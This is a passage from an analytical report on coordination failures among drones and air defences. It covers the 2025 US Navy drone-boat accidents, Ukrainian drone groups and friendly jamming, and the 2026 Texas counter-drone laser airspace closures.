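Investigators traced the drone boat accident to an operator on the dock who had accidentally sent a message removing the drone's safety lock. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company. A Navy command had earlier told DefenseScoop that an "inadvertent command" had started the drone's engine, but would not say whether a person or a technical fault had sent it (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

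In July, during another test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters published video of the crash on 20 August 2025 and named the makers as BlackSea and its rival Saronic. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the stalled boat by sight as Saronic's Corsair and the other as a GARC.

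Reuters attributes the June and July accidents to software failure and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. This is the most direct evidence of an interface failure, but it comes from one unnamed person, and Reuters does not say whose software was running in July. Manson's account supports the explanation of the June accident well, but the cause of the July collision is much less certain.

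| | Tornado, March 2003 | Towed boat, June 2025 | Collision, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty component | IFF equipment on the aircraft, probably without power; missile description too broad | None reported | One boat stalled after a software fault |
| Faulty interface | Battery lacked the Mode 1 codes that coalition aircraft used | A remote message could unlock autonomous mode on a boat under tow | Reported breakdown between onboard systems and outside software |
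| Missing shared picture | Poor link to headquarters; return procedure ignored Patriot positions | Boat did not clearly show which mode it was in | Not reported |
| Human error | Crew trusted a wrong classification, as their training encouraged | Operator sent the wrong command | Reported, without details |

After the June accident, the Navy stopped the activity for a safety review and added procedures. The drone boats got a prominent display of their mode and a physical button to block accidental commands, and rival companies agreed to share safety lessons. After the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought the technology for the tests, suspended an L3Harris contract worth nearly $20 million, according to two of Reuters's sources. The Navy's drone-boat buying office also came under review after a series of setbacks. Replicator reached its August deadline with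 hundreds of drones instead of thousands.

The Navy kept using drones, with better results. In autumn 2025, air and sea drones launched from one warship sank the retired frigate Simpson while command centres ashore coordinated the attack, according to Small Wars Journal's *Drone Swarm vs. US Navy Frigate* (2026). In July 2026, Janes reported that three Corsairs had struck an Iranian naval base, the first time US forces had used sea drones in combat. These successes show that the boats can reach a target, but they are weaker evidence that the harbour problem has been solved, because a boat on a one-way attack does not have to return through its own side's traffic.

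### Passing a test alone and failing together

On 23 June the drone's engine and steering worked, and its software tried to keep 80 metres clear of other boats, which is a sensible rule at sea. The rule became dangerous because the drone was roped to the boat it was trying to avoid. The Basque doctoral thesis had found something similar in simulations of robots joined by springs. Neither testing the GARC in open water nor testing a towboat with an ordinary hull in tow would have revealed the problem.

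In April that year, the Navy's buying office had announced a successful demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea's boats. The Tornado's IFF had passed its check on the ground, and Patriot was good at shooting down missiles. Each result was useful to the people responsible for that piece of equipment, but a defence planner needed to know whether a Tornado with an IFF that wasn't responding could fly home safely past a Patriot battery with a missing radio, and no one had the job of testing that.

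But gaps between tests are unlikely to be the whole explanation. According to Hawley's history of Patriot, several operational tests had already shown that the system sometimes misclassified what it detected. The people in charge knew about this weakness, but the developers assumed that the operators would catch the mistakes, never checked whether they could, and mostly dismissed the human problems as training issues to sort out later.

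Better testing of combinations would help more with the drone boat accident in June than with the Tornado, because engineers can tow a drone boat and send it every command in the list, but they cannot easily prove that friendly fire from Patriot units is rare enough. If each of 60 Patriot units had met each of the 41,000 flights once, there would have been about 2.5 million encounters, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three mistakes. By the same arithmetic that limits the testing of drone swarms, engineers would need about three million encounters without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was that low.

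### What decentralised control would change

These accidents are imperfect guides to swarms, because the Patriot crew were people and the boats were not dividing up tasks. Some of the causes would probably get worse under decentralised control, and others might become easier to manage.

The most worrying problem is the missing shared picture. The Patriot battery was isolated by bad luck, because its radio equipment was late. A swarm that has to work through jamming will be isolated regularly, and its designers intend it to keep operating. If its drones are armed and may fire in self-defence, a break in the network cuts them off from information that could correct a false identification, but they still have permission to shoot. Drones on each side of the break could then make different decisions about the same aircraft.

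Decentralised communication could also have helped that battery, which depended on a single neighbour to relay its messages. A network with several routes can lose one and still deliver the codes. But the aircraft, the batteries and their headquarters would all have to be on the same network, and in 2003 they mostly were not. Similarly, robots in a swarm can communicate perfectly with each other and still be unable to communicate with anyone outside it.

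One drone's bad position reading can mislead a whole group that divides its work by auction. To expose faults, designers could make neighbouring drones challenge each other at regular intervals, much as Strike Command wanted aircraft to do after take-off. Such a check might have revealed the Tornado's fault before the aircraft crossed into Iraq.

A swarm of identical drones from one maker has only one internal interface to test, which is simpler than the Navy's mixture of hulls and programs. A group with six makers has fifteen possible pairings. A common standard saves engineers from writing a translation for each, but every maker still has to interpret the standard the same way. The 80-metre rule, for example, would have satisfied a standard that said only that boats must avoid obstacles. Later Pentagon command software faces the same difficulty.

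The operator's mistake in June unlocked one boat. If the boats had relayed commands to each other, it might have unlocked the whole line. A central controller can spread a mistake just as widely, but the operator can cancel it from one place. The towboat captain had no way to stop the drone, and a swarm would leave him with more drones he could not stop.

### Whether better data links would prevent friendly fire

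Supporters of automation can fairly reply that the Tornado was shot down because the Patriot battery had too little connection to other radars, not because it had too much technology. A battery that receives reliable tracks from other radars, and has software that matches them correctly, should catch a mistake faster than a tired crew of two. The British inquiry supports this argument, with its finding that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have saved the aircraft. The Defense Science Board likewise expected MEADS, Patriot's planned successor, to keep crews better informed because its design linked it closely to other air-defence systems.

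The benefit of the links is also hard to see in the public record, because nobody announces that a battery correctly left a friendly aircraft alone. The number of accidents is therefore little help in estimating how many the links have prevented.

Still, a later accident suggests that links are not enough. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down a friendly F/A-18 and nearly hit another. The Navy published its findings a year later, as The Aviationist reported in *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The Navy listed a lack of cohesion across the carrier group among the causes, and said in its release, which Seawaves also carried, that the cruiser's crew had not challenged one another forcefully enough. These people all belonged to one carrier group, and an army, a police force and a delivery company have much less in common.

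On 2 March 2026, local time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived, and the cause was still under investigation, according to a statement from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). Unnamed sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). If so, a pilot made the mistake, and it cannot be blamed entirely on automatic classification on the ground. Iranian pilots later said on state television that their own intrusion had caused the confusion (Binnie, 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*), though they have an obvious interest in saying so.

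The case for better links is therefore stronger than the case for more automation. The Defense Science Board recommended connecting batteries better and giving their operators more control, so its report does not support the idea that a good network reduces the need for human control. Its safe return corridors also need no data link while an aircraft is in flight, if the pilots and batteries receive the same map beforehand and the pilots keep to it.

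A planner also has to decide what a unit may do when its link fails. One option is to restrict when it can fire, for example by making the crew wait for a second look at the track. That delay would probably have been enough to save the Tornado. Against a real anti-radiation missile, it could get the crew killed, so the right delay depends on how likely such a missile is. In March 2003 the Patriot's software was set to detect every type in the world.

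## Small drone groups on the crowded front in Ukraine

Like the Patriot crew but on a smaller scale, soldiers on the Ukrainian front often hear a drone nearby, cannot tell whose it is, and must quickly decide whether to jam it or shoot it down. Ukraine is also where analysts have seen the first known routine combat use of drones that coordinate with each other, according to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*. These groups are still small, and most of the crowding comes from the single, remotely piloted drones that outnumber them.

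### Swarmer, Pasika and the V2U

The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes software that runs on drones from many manufacturers. A typical mission uses one drone to scout and two to drop small bombs. According to *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones*, the operator sets the area to search, orders strikes on targets seen in the scout's video and can abort the mission. The drones work out when each bomber should act. Cherevko (2025), summarising a Wall Street Journal report in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, writes that the drones can also adjust if a battery runs low.

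A Ukrainian officer told that newspaper that his unit had used the system more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Autonomous Drone Swarm Against Russian Forces* mentions reports of groups of eight drones in combat and successful tests with up to 25. Swarmer, which designed the software for up to 690 drones, was then preparing a test with 100. A 2026 Economist article, reprinted in The Straits Times as *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, still gives 25 as the largest test.

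The company's best-known figure comes from its founder, Serhii Kupriienko, who told Defense One (2025) that Ukrainians had carried out more than 70,000 operations with the software. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, put the total since April 2024 at more than 100,000. Reaching even the lower figure would take about 700 units like the officer's, each with a hundred group missions. The totals count missions that the software "supported", which could include flights by a single drone, so they are weak evidence of how often drones have coordinated with each other.

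Pasika ("apiary") is a drone coordination system made by Sine Engineering in Lviv. Its drones find their own way to an area the operator has chosen and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator tells them which targets to strike. An operator in Ukraine's National Guard told The Economist that it had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults. In an interview that MEXC reposted, Sine's founders called Pasika a "human-centered coordination layer" and said it was neither an autonomous swarm nor an AI controller.

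The V2U is a Russian attack drone. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that it is probably fully autonomous, because Ukrainian analysts found no equipment in it that would let an operator control it. They did find a computer powerful enough to recognise objects and make decisions. An observer quoted in Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* described seven V2Us circling above a village in May 2025. The drones then reportedly dived at cars and people in the village's marketplace.

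Sources disagree on whether those seven drones were a swarm. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) says only that the V2U "may have" such a capability. Rozouvan's *Still significant limits on UAV swarms* reports that Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, Ukraine's head of electronic and cyber warfare, said in July 2026 that Russia had not yet achieved swarming. He uses the word for AI software that coordinates several drones in a strike without an operator. Drones that only watch each other's markings might not meet that definition.

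| | What the drones decide | What the operator decides | Largest group reported in combat | Largest group reported in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer | When each bomber acts; changes when a battery runs low | Search area, targets, whether to strike or abort | Usually 3, reportedly up to 8 | 25 |
| Pasika | Route to the area and how to wait there | Area, targets and when to strike | Not stated | Not stated |
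| V2U | Route, targets and probably the order of attack | Apparently nothing after launch | 7 seen together | Not known |

Swarmer's groups come closest to decentralised control because the drones work out part of the plan by messaging each other, though a person still chooses the targets.

### How one V2U can upset the others

The Economist's article describes the V2U's coordination as a queue. Each drone's wing colour shows its place in the order of priority. A red drone might have the most important task and an orange drone the next. If the orange drone sees the red one fail, it takes over the red drone's task. The method needs no radio, so jamming cannot interrupt it, but each drone has to keep the one ahead in view. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move up the queue out of turn and cause those behind it to do the same.

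Suppose red, orange, yellow and green drones have tasks 1 to 4, and a cloud hides red from orange. Orange cannot tell whether red has failed or is just hidden. If it assumes that red has failed, it moves up to task 1. Yellow bases its task on orange's, so it moves up to task 2, and green then moves up to task 3, even though both could see the drones ahead of them the whole time. Red is still heading for task 1, so two drones now have that task and none has task 4.

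In the earlier search for a walker, a network partition made drone B duplicate A's work, but C carried on as before. A queue is more fragile because one drone's error passes to every drone behind it. In a queue of seven, six drones could move to the wrong task if the second drone loses sight of the leader, but only one would if the last drone loses sight of the one ahead. If all six lines of sight were equally likely to fail, a single failure would send an average of 3.5 drones to the wrong task. A and B could exchange records to correct their mistake, but drones without radios cannot, and an attack drone that has already dived cannot return to its place.

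This is a plausible weakness rather than a documented accident. Even the colour scheme is uncertain, because Calibre Defence's observer mentioned markings on only one of the seven drones.

### Why Ukrainian jammers bring down Ukrainian drones

A jammer transmits on the frequencies a drone uses, so the drone cannot pick out its pilot's signal. It affects every drone listening on those frequencies, whichever side owns it. In Baker's *Ukraine's electronic warfare fight against Russian drones is so chaotic*, Ukrainian drone operator Dimko Zhluktenko says that Ukraine's Shark reconnaissance drones share frequencies with Russia's Zala drones. Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* describes how some jammed drones fly on and others turn back to where they last had a stable signal, depending on their programming. A friendly drone may therefore cross airspace its pilot never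 planned to use.

The number of drones makes this hard to manage. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, reports that seven Ukrainian companies made drones in 2022 and more than 500 did by 2025, when the armed forces used over 200,000 drones a month. Many are first-person-view drones, or FPVs, which a pilot steers through goggles that show the drone's camera view. FPVs evolved from hobbyists' racing drones, and their cheap radios work on only a few frequencies.

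Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months in 2024 and 2025 flying first-person-view (FPV) drones as a volunteer in the Donbas. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes as many as a dozen teams competing for a handful of frequencies. One unit might also get its drones from numerous organisations that built them differently, so a planner could not assume that two drones of the same type would have the same radio.

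Ukrainian infantry and vehicles often carry small jammers. Jajcay says that soldiers who heard a drone switched on their jammers without waiting to find out whose it was. The operator in Business Insider's *Soldiers in Ukraine panic and jam everything* also describes frightened infantry jamming every frequency they can. In Topky's *Šokujúce priznanie ukrajinských vojakov*, a Slovak report from 2026, Nikita Rozhkov of the Ukrainian manufacturer Frontline Robotics says that when something resembling a drone is less than a hundred metres away, shooting it down may be the safer choice.

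### How many drones are lost this way

The most useful public figures come from Jajcay's record of his own team's sorties. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting his other figures, assuming the categories do not overlap.

| Result of sortie | Share |
|---|---|
| Hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Failed because of enemy jamming | 31% |
| Reached the target but did not explode | About 10% |
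| Failed because of Ukrainian jamming without advance warning | About 3% |
| Failed because of another drone's signal, Ukrainian or Russian | At least 3% |
| Other failures | About 10% |

Friendly jamming therefore caused about one sortie in 33 to fail. Jajcay does not say how many sorties he counted. If there were 200, six losses would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 6 per cent. A pilot who loses video may also have to guess whether the jammer was friendly or Russian. Collisions between radio signals add to the losses, but some of those signals came from Russian drones. At 200,000 drones a month, a 3 per cent loss would mean 6,000 drones, though nobody knows whether Jajcay's team, which worked in one of the most heavily contested sectors, was typical.

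Crowding also stops some missions from taking off, which the 43 per cent success rate does not reflect. When Jajcay includes missions that his team had to decline, the rate falls to between 20 and 30 per cent, which implies that between 30 and 53 per cent of requested missions never took off. Bad weather and broken equipment explain some of these, but his team also had to stay on the ground, sometimes for hours, while Ukrainian jammers were working.

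Other estimates are less helpful. Robert Brovdi, who commanded a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Ukrinform that 20 to 40 per cent of FPVs succeeded on either side (*Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces*). That fits Jajcay's experience but does not separate friendly jamming from other causes of failure. Ukrainian News' *Every second russian drone falls due to action of "friendly" EW systems* repeats a claim that Russian jammers disable about half of Russia's own drones. Ukrainian News took the claim from Forbes, which cited an American analyst, and does not explain how anyone counted the losses.

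Switching off the jammers would be a poor solution. Maksym Skoretskyi, head of electronic warfare for Ukraine's Ground Forces, says that jamming neutralises more than half of enemy aerial targets (*More than 50% of enemy aerial targets are jammed by EW systems*). He has a reason to give a high figure, but Jajcay's record also suggests that jamming is worth having, since Russian jammers stopped 31 per cent of his team's flights. A commander might reasonably accept losing three friendly drones in a hundred for that much protection.

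### Warnings, frequencies, software and a new service

The simplest remedy is advance notice. Jammer crews usually warned Jajcay's team before transmitting, so the drones stayed on the ground instead of crashing. Drone crews also message nearby units, in effect asking them not to shoot. These warnings don't help when they fail to reach the soldier holding the jammer, and preventing some crashes this way causes long delays.

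Teams also take turns on the available frequencies. Jajcay's team sometimes waited half an hour for one to become free. When two drones flew on the same channel, they usually crashed. Manufacturers have since moved beyond the two main bands that FPVs used in 2023, and more drones now switch frequency automatically during flight. Molloy reports that this has made jamming harder. Jammer operators need more equipment to cover the wider range, and gaps in coverage remain along the front.

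Fibre-optic drones avoid the problem because they receive commands through a thin cable that unwinds as they fly, so they need no frequency and jammers cannot affect them. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that they now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, which is strong evidence that units find them useful. But cables do not stop nervous infantry from shooting at drones. They also tie each drone to its own pilot, and Jajcay says that they can snag or tangle if the drone circles. Pasika's drones circle while they wait. The remedy that Ukrainian units have most visibly adopted therefore suits single piloted drones better than coordinated groups.

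Software can give units a shared picture of planned flights. DELTA, the Ukrainian military's digital map of the battlefield, has a module called Mission Control. It works in roughly four steps, as Militarnyi's *DELTA Update Will Allow to Plan UAV Crews’ Missions* and ministry announcements describe them:

1. A commander allocates areas to units and plans routes for their crews.
2. Each crew enters its type of drone, its route and its mission.
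3. Planners coordinate the flights with jamming and air-defence units.
4. Crews report the result, which commanders up to the General Staff can see within minutes.

At an earlier stage, more than 300 units used the Mission Control module for about 900 missions a day, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *The Mission Control module is now accessible to all DELTA users*. In late January 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, ordered all drone crews to use it. The ministry's *Over 150,000 digital reports* records more than 150,000 completed missions by early March, or around 4,000 a day. The ministry also abolished two paper reports that could take a busy unit several hours, and its *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem* says every corps now uses the system.

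That growth is impressive, but the ministry has measured use, not friendly losses. A report filed after landing helps commanders judge performance and buy better drones, but only a plan filed before take-off, as in a civilian flight registry, can stop a friendly jammer crew from bringing the drone down. Soldiers in a trench also need to receive that plan and trust it. Rozhkov still listed friendly fire and friendly jamming among the main causes of lost equipment in 2026, which suggests that the problem persisted after the software was introduced, although it may have become less frequent.

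Ukraine has also created the Unmanned Systems Forces, the first separate military branch in any country for drones and ground and sea robots. A single service can train crews in the same procedures and press for compatible equipment. Molloy finds that the industry has begun to move from a "zoo of drones" towards common designs, but her study does not show how much the new service contributed to this. The service's reach is also limited, because ordinary brigades have their own drone companies and infantry outside the service carry jammers. Zhluktenko, who belongs to the Unmanned Systems Forces, told Business Insider that friendly jamming had recently hit his own unit.

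### Whether NATO should adopt these groups quickly

Writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Fink and Westlake argue that NATO cannot treat coordinated drones as a distant technology. They give the usual military reasons, that one operator can supervise several drones and that the group can keep working through jamming. NATO countries already own advanced drones but have not consistently built this kind of coordination into their training, purchasing and doctrine. Fink and Westlake acknowledge that they develop such systems themselves.

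The best evidence for small drone groups is that they need fewer people. Kupriienko and the Ukrainian officer both say that Swarmer cuts the crew for a mission from nine to three. For a group of three drones, that would be one person per drone instead of three. The real reduction is probably smaller, because drone crews also depend on drivers, engineers and people who prepare the bombs. Even so, it matters to an army short of trained operators, and it does not require fully autonomous drones.

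Robert Tollast also supports buying the technology but doubts that true swarms have arrived. In RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, he writes that armies have not used swarms "on any meaningful scale" in Ukraine, and he prefers to call what exists "single operator, multi-platform" operation. Pavlenko says that swarming software "is not combat proven yet". Both can be right even if Swarmer's mission count is accurate, because that count does not measure how much the drones decided for themselves. In September 2026, Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reported a case that fits Tollast's description, in which one Ukrainian unit was using a single pilot to run a raid by five bombers.

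Jajcay is more sceptical about the value of the drones. He would probably advise NATO against buying FPVs, because mortars could have carried out most of his team's missions more cheaply. Better coordination would not change that, but it might address his biggest complaint, the unreliable radio link between pilot and drone, if the drones could fly part of the way without that link.

But this also exposes a tension between two of Fink and Westlake's promises, that the operator makes the final decision to strike and that the group can keep working when communications fail. Both hold if drones without a link only search, wait or return. If the drones carry on with an attack, they rely on a decision that the operator can no longer change, and Fink and Westlake admit that there may then be little chance to correct bad information. The V2U appears to go further still, since it has no control link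 that could be jammed or used to call it back.

Larger groups would also add to the crowding, because they have more messages to send over the same frequencies. Straight Arrow News reported that early Swarmer missions overloaded their own network. Some Ukrainian analysts expect mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years, largely because of this problem. A piloted FPV can wait on the ground for half an hour until a channel is free, but a group that coordinates by radio needs one throughout its flight.

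## The Texas airspace closures of February 2026

Twice in about two weeks in February 2026, someone in Texas fired a laser at what they believed was a hostile drone, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, closed airspace. A Ukrainian soldier who hears an unknown drone has seconds to act and often nobody to ask. The people involved in Texas were not in a battle and all worked for the same government, yet they still took each other by surprise. As far as anyone has reported, neither incident involved a swarm. The first target may have been a party balloon, and the second was a single small drone that belonged to the US border agency.

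### El Paso, 10 and 11 February

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth approved lending the laser to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), according to DefenseScoop's *Customs and Border Protection personnel — not U.S. troops — used military laser* (2026). Soldiers from the military's border task force trained CBP staff to use it, although the soldiers themselves had no authority to shoot down drones in that area. The FAA was worried about the danger to passenger aircraft, and its officials were due to discuss this with the Pentagon on 20 February.

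Early in the week of 9 February, CBP staff fired the laser without waiting, near Fort Bliss, an Army base next to El Paso International Airport. An official told ABC News that the staff had not informed the FAA (*FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser*, 2026).

Late on Tuesday 10 February, the FAA banned all flights below 18,000 feet within ten miles of El Paso for ten days, citing only "special security reasons". *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser triggered El Paso airspace* (Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) quotes a controller telling a pilot that the tower had learned of the ban 30 minutes to an hour earlier. The notice warned that the government might use deadly force against any aircraft posing an imminent threat. The ban would have run until 21 February, the day after the scheduled meeting, which suggests that the FAA meant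 to keep aircraft away until it had settled the question of the laser.

The FAA lifted the ban after about eight hours. *Senator seeks US watchdog probe into Texas drone incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the FAA had not told the White House before closing the airspace, and that the White House then intervened. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (2026), the FAA reopened the airspace in exchange for the Pentagon's agreement to delay further tests until after a safety review. A similar ban around Santa Teresa, New Mexico, about 15 miles from the airport, was still in force that day.

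The closure led airlines to cancel seven arrivals and seven departures, The Texas Tribune reported. Medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away. El Paso's mayor, Renard Johnson, heard about the ban only after the alert went out, and he told reporters that nobody should close the airspace over a major city without consulting its hospitals and airport. The FAA had not consulted the city, and CBP had similarly failed to coordinate with the FAA.

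### Cartel drones or a balloon

The administration blamed Mexican drug cartels. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, said that the FAA and the Pentagon had acted swiftly against a cartel drone incursion and that "the threat has been neutralized". An unnamed administration official told ABC News that the Pentagon had disabled the drones, but offered no evidence. The Pentagon had nothing to add when CBS News asked when and how it had removed the threat (*Why is the U.S. government exploring using high-energy lasers*).

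Other officials, also unnamed, said the closure came from a dispute over the laser. Several told CBS News that CBP thought it was firing at foreign drones but had brought down at least one party balloon. According to NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026), the object appears to have been a balloon made of Mylar, a shiny plastic film.

The dispute is the better explanation for the closure. Several news organisations heard about the dispute from their own sources, and the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, later told a closed briefing that the El Paso operation "was not well coordinated". Cartel drones alone would not explain a ten-day ban. The Department of Homeland Security had counted more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border in the second half of 2024, about 148 a day, and the FAA had not normally closed airspace in response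 to such flights.

It is much less certain what CBP hit. The claim that it hit a balloon comes only from unnamed sources. A congressional aide told Reuters that CBP had reportedly taken down four suspected cartel drones, while the Associated Press reported in Fortune (2026) that the laser hit nothing. CBP may have fired more than once, so it could have hit both a balloon and a drone.

It is also unclear whether the FAA was reacting to a shot CBP had already fired or to a planned second use. The first Associated Press account, *Pete Hegseth’s plan to test anti-cartel lasers shut down the El Paso* (Kim, Finley and colleagues, 2026), described a Pentagon test that might not have taken place. According to later versions, CBP had used the laser. The administration has said the incidents are classified, so the remaining questions are hard to settle from outside.

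### Fort Hancock, 25 February

Two weeks later, soldiers near Fort Hancock, a border town about 50 miles southeast of El Paso, used a laser to shoot down a CBP drone flying in military airspace. A Pentagon official quoted by the Daily Herald said that CBP had not told the Defense Department it was flying there, so the soldiers suspected a threat.

In a joint statement, the Pentagon, CBP and the FAA described the target only as a "seemingly threatening" unmanned aircraft and promised better communication. Members of Congress were the first to say publicly whose it was. US officials then confirmed the owner to Altman and Newdick (2026), whose article *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* adds that the weapon was a LOCUST laser made by AeroVironment. The FAA acted and the news came out on 26 February, which some reports mistakenly give as the date of the shootdown.

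The drone's ownership is therefore better established than anything about the El Paso target. The physical danger also appears to have been lower, since the agencies said the soldiers fired far from populated areas and with no commercial aircraft nearby.

The FAA widened an existing flight restriction around the town and set it to last until 24 June. Air ambulances and rescue aircraft could still enter if they called the regional air traffic control centre in Albuquerque, which would check with the military border task force. This is ordinary deconfliction, and a similar procedure would probably have saved the drone if CBP had used it before launch. The agencies would have needed a telephone number and a rule about who had to call it, but no new technology.

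### Who may fly, shoot and close the airspace

The agencies could surprise each other partly because US law divides these powers among them.

| | Who has the power | What limits it | What happened in February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying a drone | Agencies and private operators | FAA restrictions on the area | CBP flew in military airspace without telling the soldiers there |
| Shooting down a drone | The Pentagon, to protect its bases and missions; Homeland Security and some other law enforcement agencies | Neither military bases nor border patrols give the Pentagon a general right to police the air | CBP fired near El Paso; soldiers fired at Fort Hancock |
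| Closing airspace | The FAA | Political pressure, in this case | The FAA closed El Paso without warning the White House or the city |
| Being told about a shot | The FAA | The military must notify it of any counter-drone action in US airspace | The FAA and the Pentagon disagree about what they owed each other beforehand |

The disagreement in the last row concerns section 130i, a law that lets the military act against drones that threaten its installations and missions. Mark Ditlevson, the nominee for a senior Pentagon post in homeland defence, told a Senate committee that 14 months of coordination had preceded the El Paso incident and that section 130i did not require FAA approval. Tammy Duckworth, the senior Democrat on the Senate's aviation subcommittee, disputed this in a letter published in her office's *Duckworth Demands Joint Investigation into Trump Administration’s Failures* (2026).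 She pointed out that the same law requires the Pentagon and the FAA to assess the risk to the airspace before the military uses this power. The FAA said the Pentagon had not supplied the data for that assessment.

Both sides may be reading the law correctly, because a duty to assess a risk together is weaker than a duty to obtain permission. If the FAA cannot forbid the shot, its strongest unilateral option is to close the airspace to other aircraft. That may be why a dispute between two agencies grounded a whole city's flights.

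Section 130i also does not easily justify what happened near El Paso, because it gives powers to the Pentagon, and CBP fired the laser. Both agencies told congressional aides they believed they could use it without the FAA's prior approval. Lending the laser to CBP had made it unclear whose rules applied. The civilians trained to use it believed they were allowed to fire it, although the soldiers who trained them were not.

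An Associated Press explainer in The Independent, *What to know about the counter drone technology that triggered the closure*, reports that two months before the closure, Congress agreed to let more law enforcement agencies take down drones if they had the right training. Each agency that gains this power also has to know about everyone else's drones. After Fort Hancock, three senior House Democrats said the White House had sidestepped a bipartisan proposal to train operators and fix coordination problems.

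### The safety tests at White Sands

On 7 and 8 March, the Pentagon, the FAA and about half a dozen other agencies tested the Army Multi-Purpose High Energy Laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. DefenseScoop's *Inside a ‘first of its kind’ counter-drone laser test* (2026) explains that they wanted to know what the beam would do to an airliner and whether the laser would stop firing automatically if an aircraft flew behind its target. A beam that misses a drone keeps going and can hit an aircraft beyond it.

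The testers fired at the fuselage of a Boeing 767 on the ground for up to eight seconds at the laser's maximum effective range. A Pentagon spokesperson said this caused no structural damage. The testers also flew several aircraft behind simulated enemy drones. Airliners broadcast their position by a radio signal called ADS-B, and the laser is supposed to shut down when it detects a signal from near its line of fire.

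The most persuasive result was unplanned. The laser switched itself off while tracking a target without firing, and the testers did not know why. They then found that an aircraft bound for Albuquerque, many miles beyond the laser's reach, had passed within one degree of the target.

On 10 April, the two agencies announced a safety agreement. The FAA (2026) said the laser had proper safety controls and did not pose "undue risk to passenger aircraft". The Pentagon's counter-drone task force declined to release the text, but told DefenseScoop that the same framework would apply from the start to any counter-drone system used in the United States (*Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser*, 2026).

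These results partly vindicate the Pentagon, whose laser now appears much less dangerous to airliners than the FAA had feared. But the FAA did not have them in February, and it got the tests only after closing the airspace. Because a laser beam weakens with distance, the reported result at maximum range is limited evidence of what would happen to an aircraft much closer to the weapon. An intact fuselage also does not show whether the beam could dazzle a pilot or disrupt electronics, two of the risks that Molly Campbell, a drone researcher at the Center for a New American Security, had described to ABC News.

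The tests were also less relevant to Fort Hancock than to El Paso. Small drones generally do not broadcast ADS-B, so this safeguard probably would not have protected CBP's drone. Colonel Scott McLellan, the task force's deputy director, says that the laser also did not fire in trials with friendly and unknown aircraft. He does not say whether any of them were small drones or how the laser identified them.

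### The joint counter-drone task force

The Pentagon set up McLellan's organisation, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, to coordinate work against drones across the federal government. It did so partly in response to mysterious drone flights over military bases in Virginia in 2023 and New Jersey in 2024. The task force advises agencies on which legal powers to use in a given situation, and it helped run the White Sands tests. It is separate from Joint Task Force-Southern Border, whose soldiers trained CBP and later shot down the agency's drone.

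The coordinating body therefore already existed when both incidents happened. Glen VanHerck, a retired general who led the US military's Northern Command, praised its work but told CBS News that it needed more power to settle "who defends what specific critical infrastructure with what specific capability". It can bring the FAA and the Pentagon to the same test range, but it probably cannot overrule either of them in a dispute like the one at El Paso.

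At a classified briefing on 4 March, leaders of the Pentagon, Homeland Security and the FAA acknowledged serious failures between their agencies, according to a letter from Senator Maria Cantwell published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026). In her letter of 13 March, Duckworth asked the three departments' inspectors general, their internal watchdogs, to investigate jointly. She compared the incidents to the 2025 collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington, which killed 67 people after the FAA and the Army failed to share data on close calls.

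In June, a House committee approved two amendments that Gabe Vasquez, a New Mexico congressman, had proposed to the annual defence bill. They would require the Pentagon to report on the El Paso closure and on its coordination with the FAA and Homeland Security (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport*). The full House had not yet voted on them.

Soldiers on the border resumed using the laser in late August, shooting down three drones they linked to cartels. By early September, the military reported 11 drones destroyed in ten days and a fall of about 75 per cent in suspected drone activity in the Rio Grande Valley, according to AVweb's *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%*. AVweb also mentions new procedures for coordinating with the FAA. This is encouraging, but the figures come from the force that fired the laser and cover a short period,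 when smugglers may have stayed at home or moved elsewhere.

### What a swarm would change

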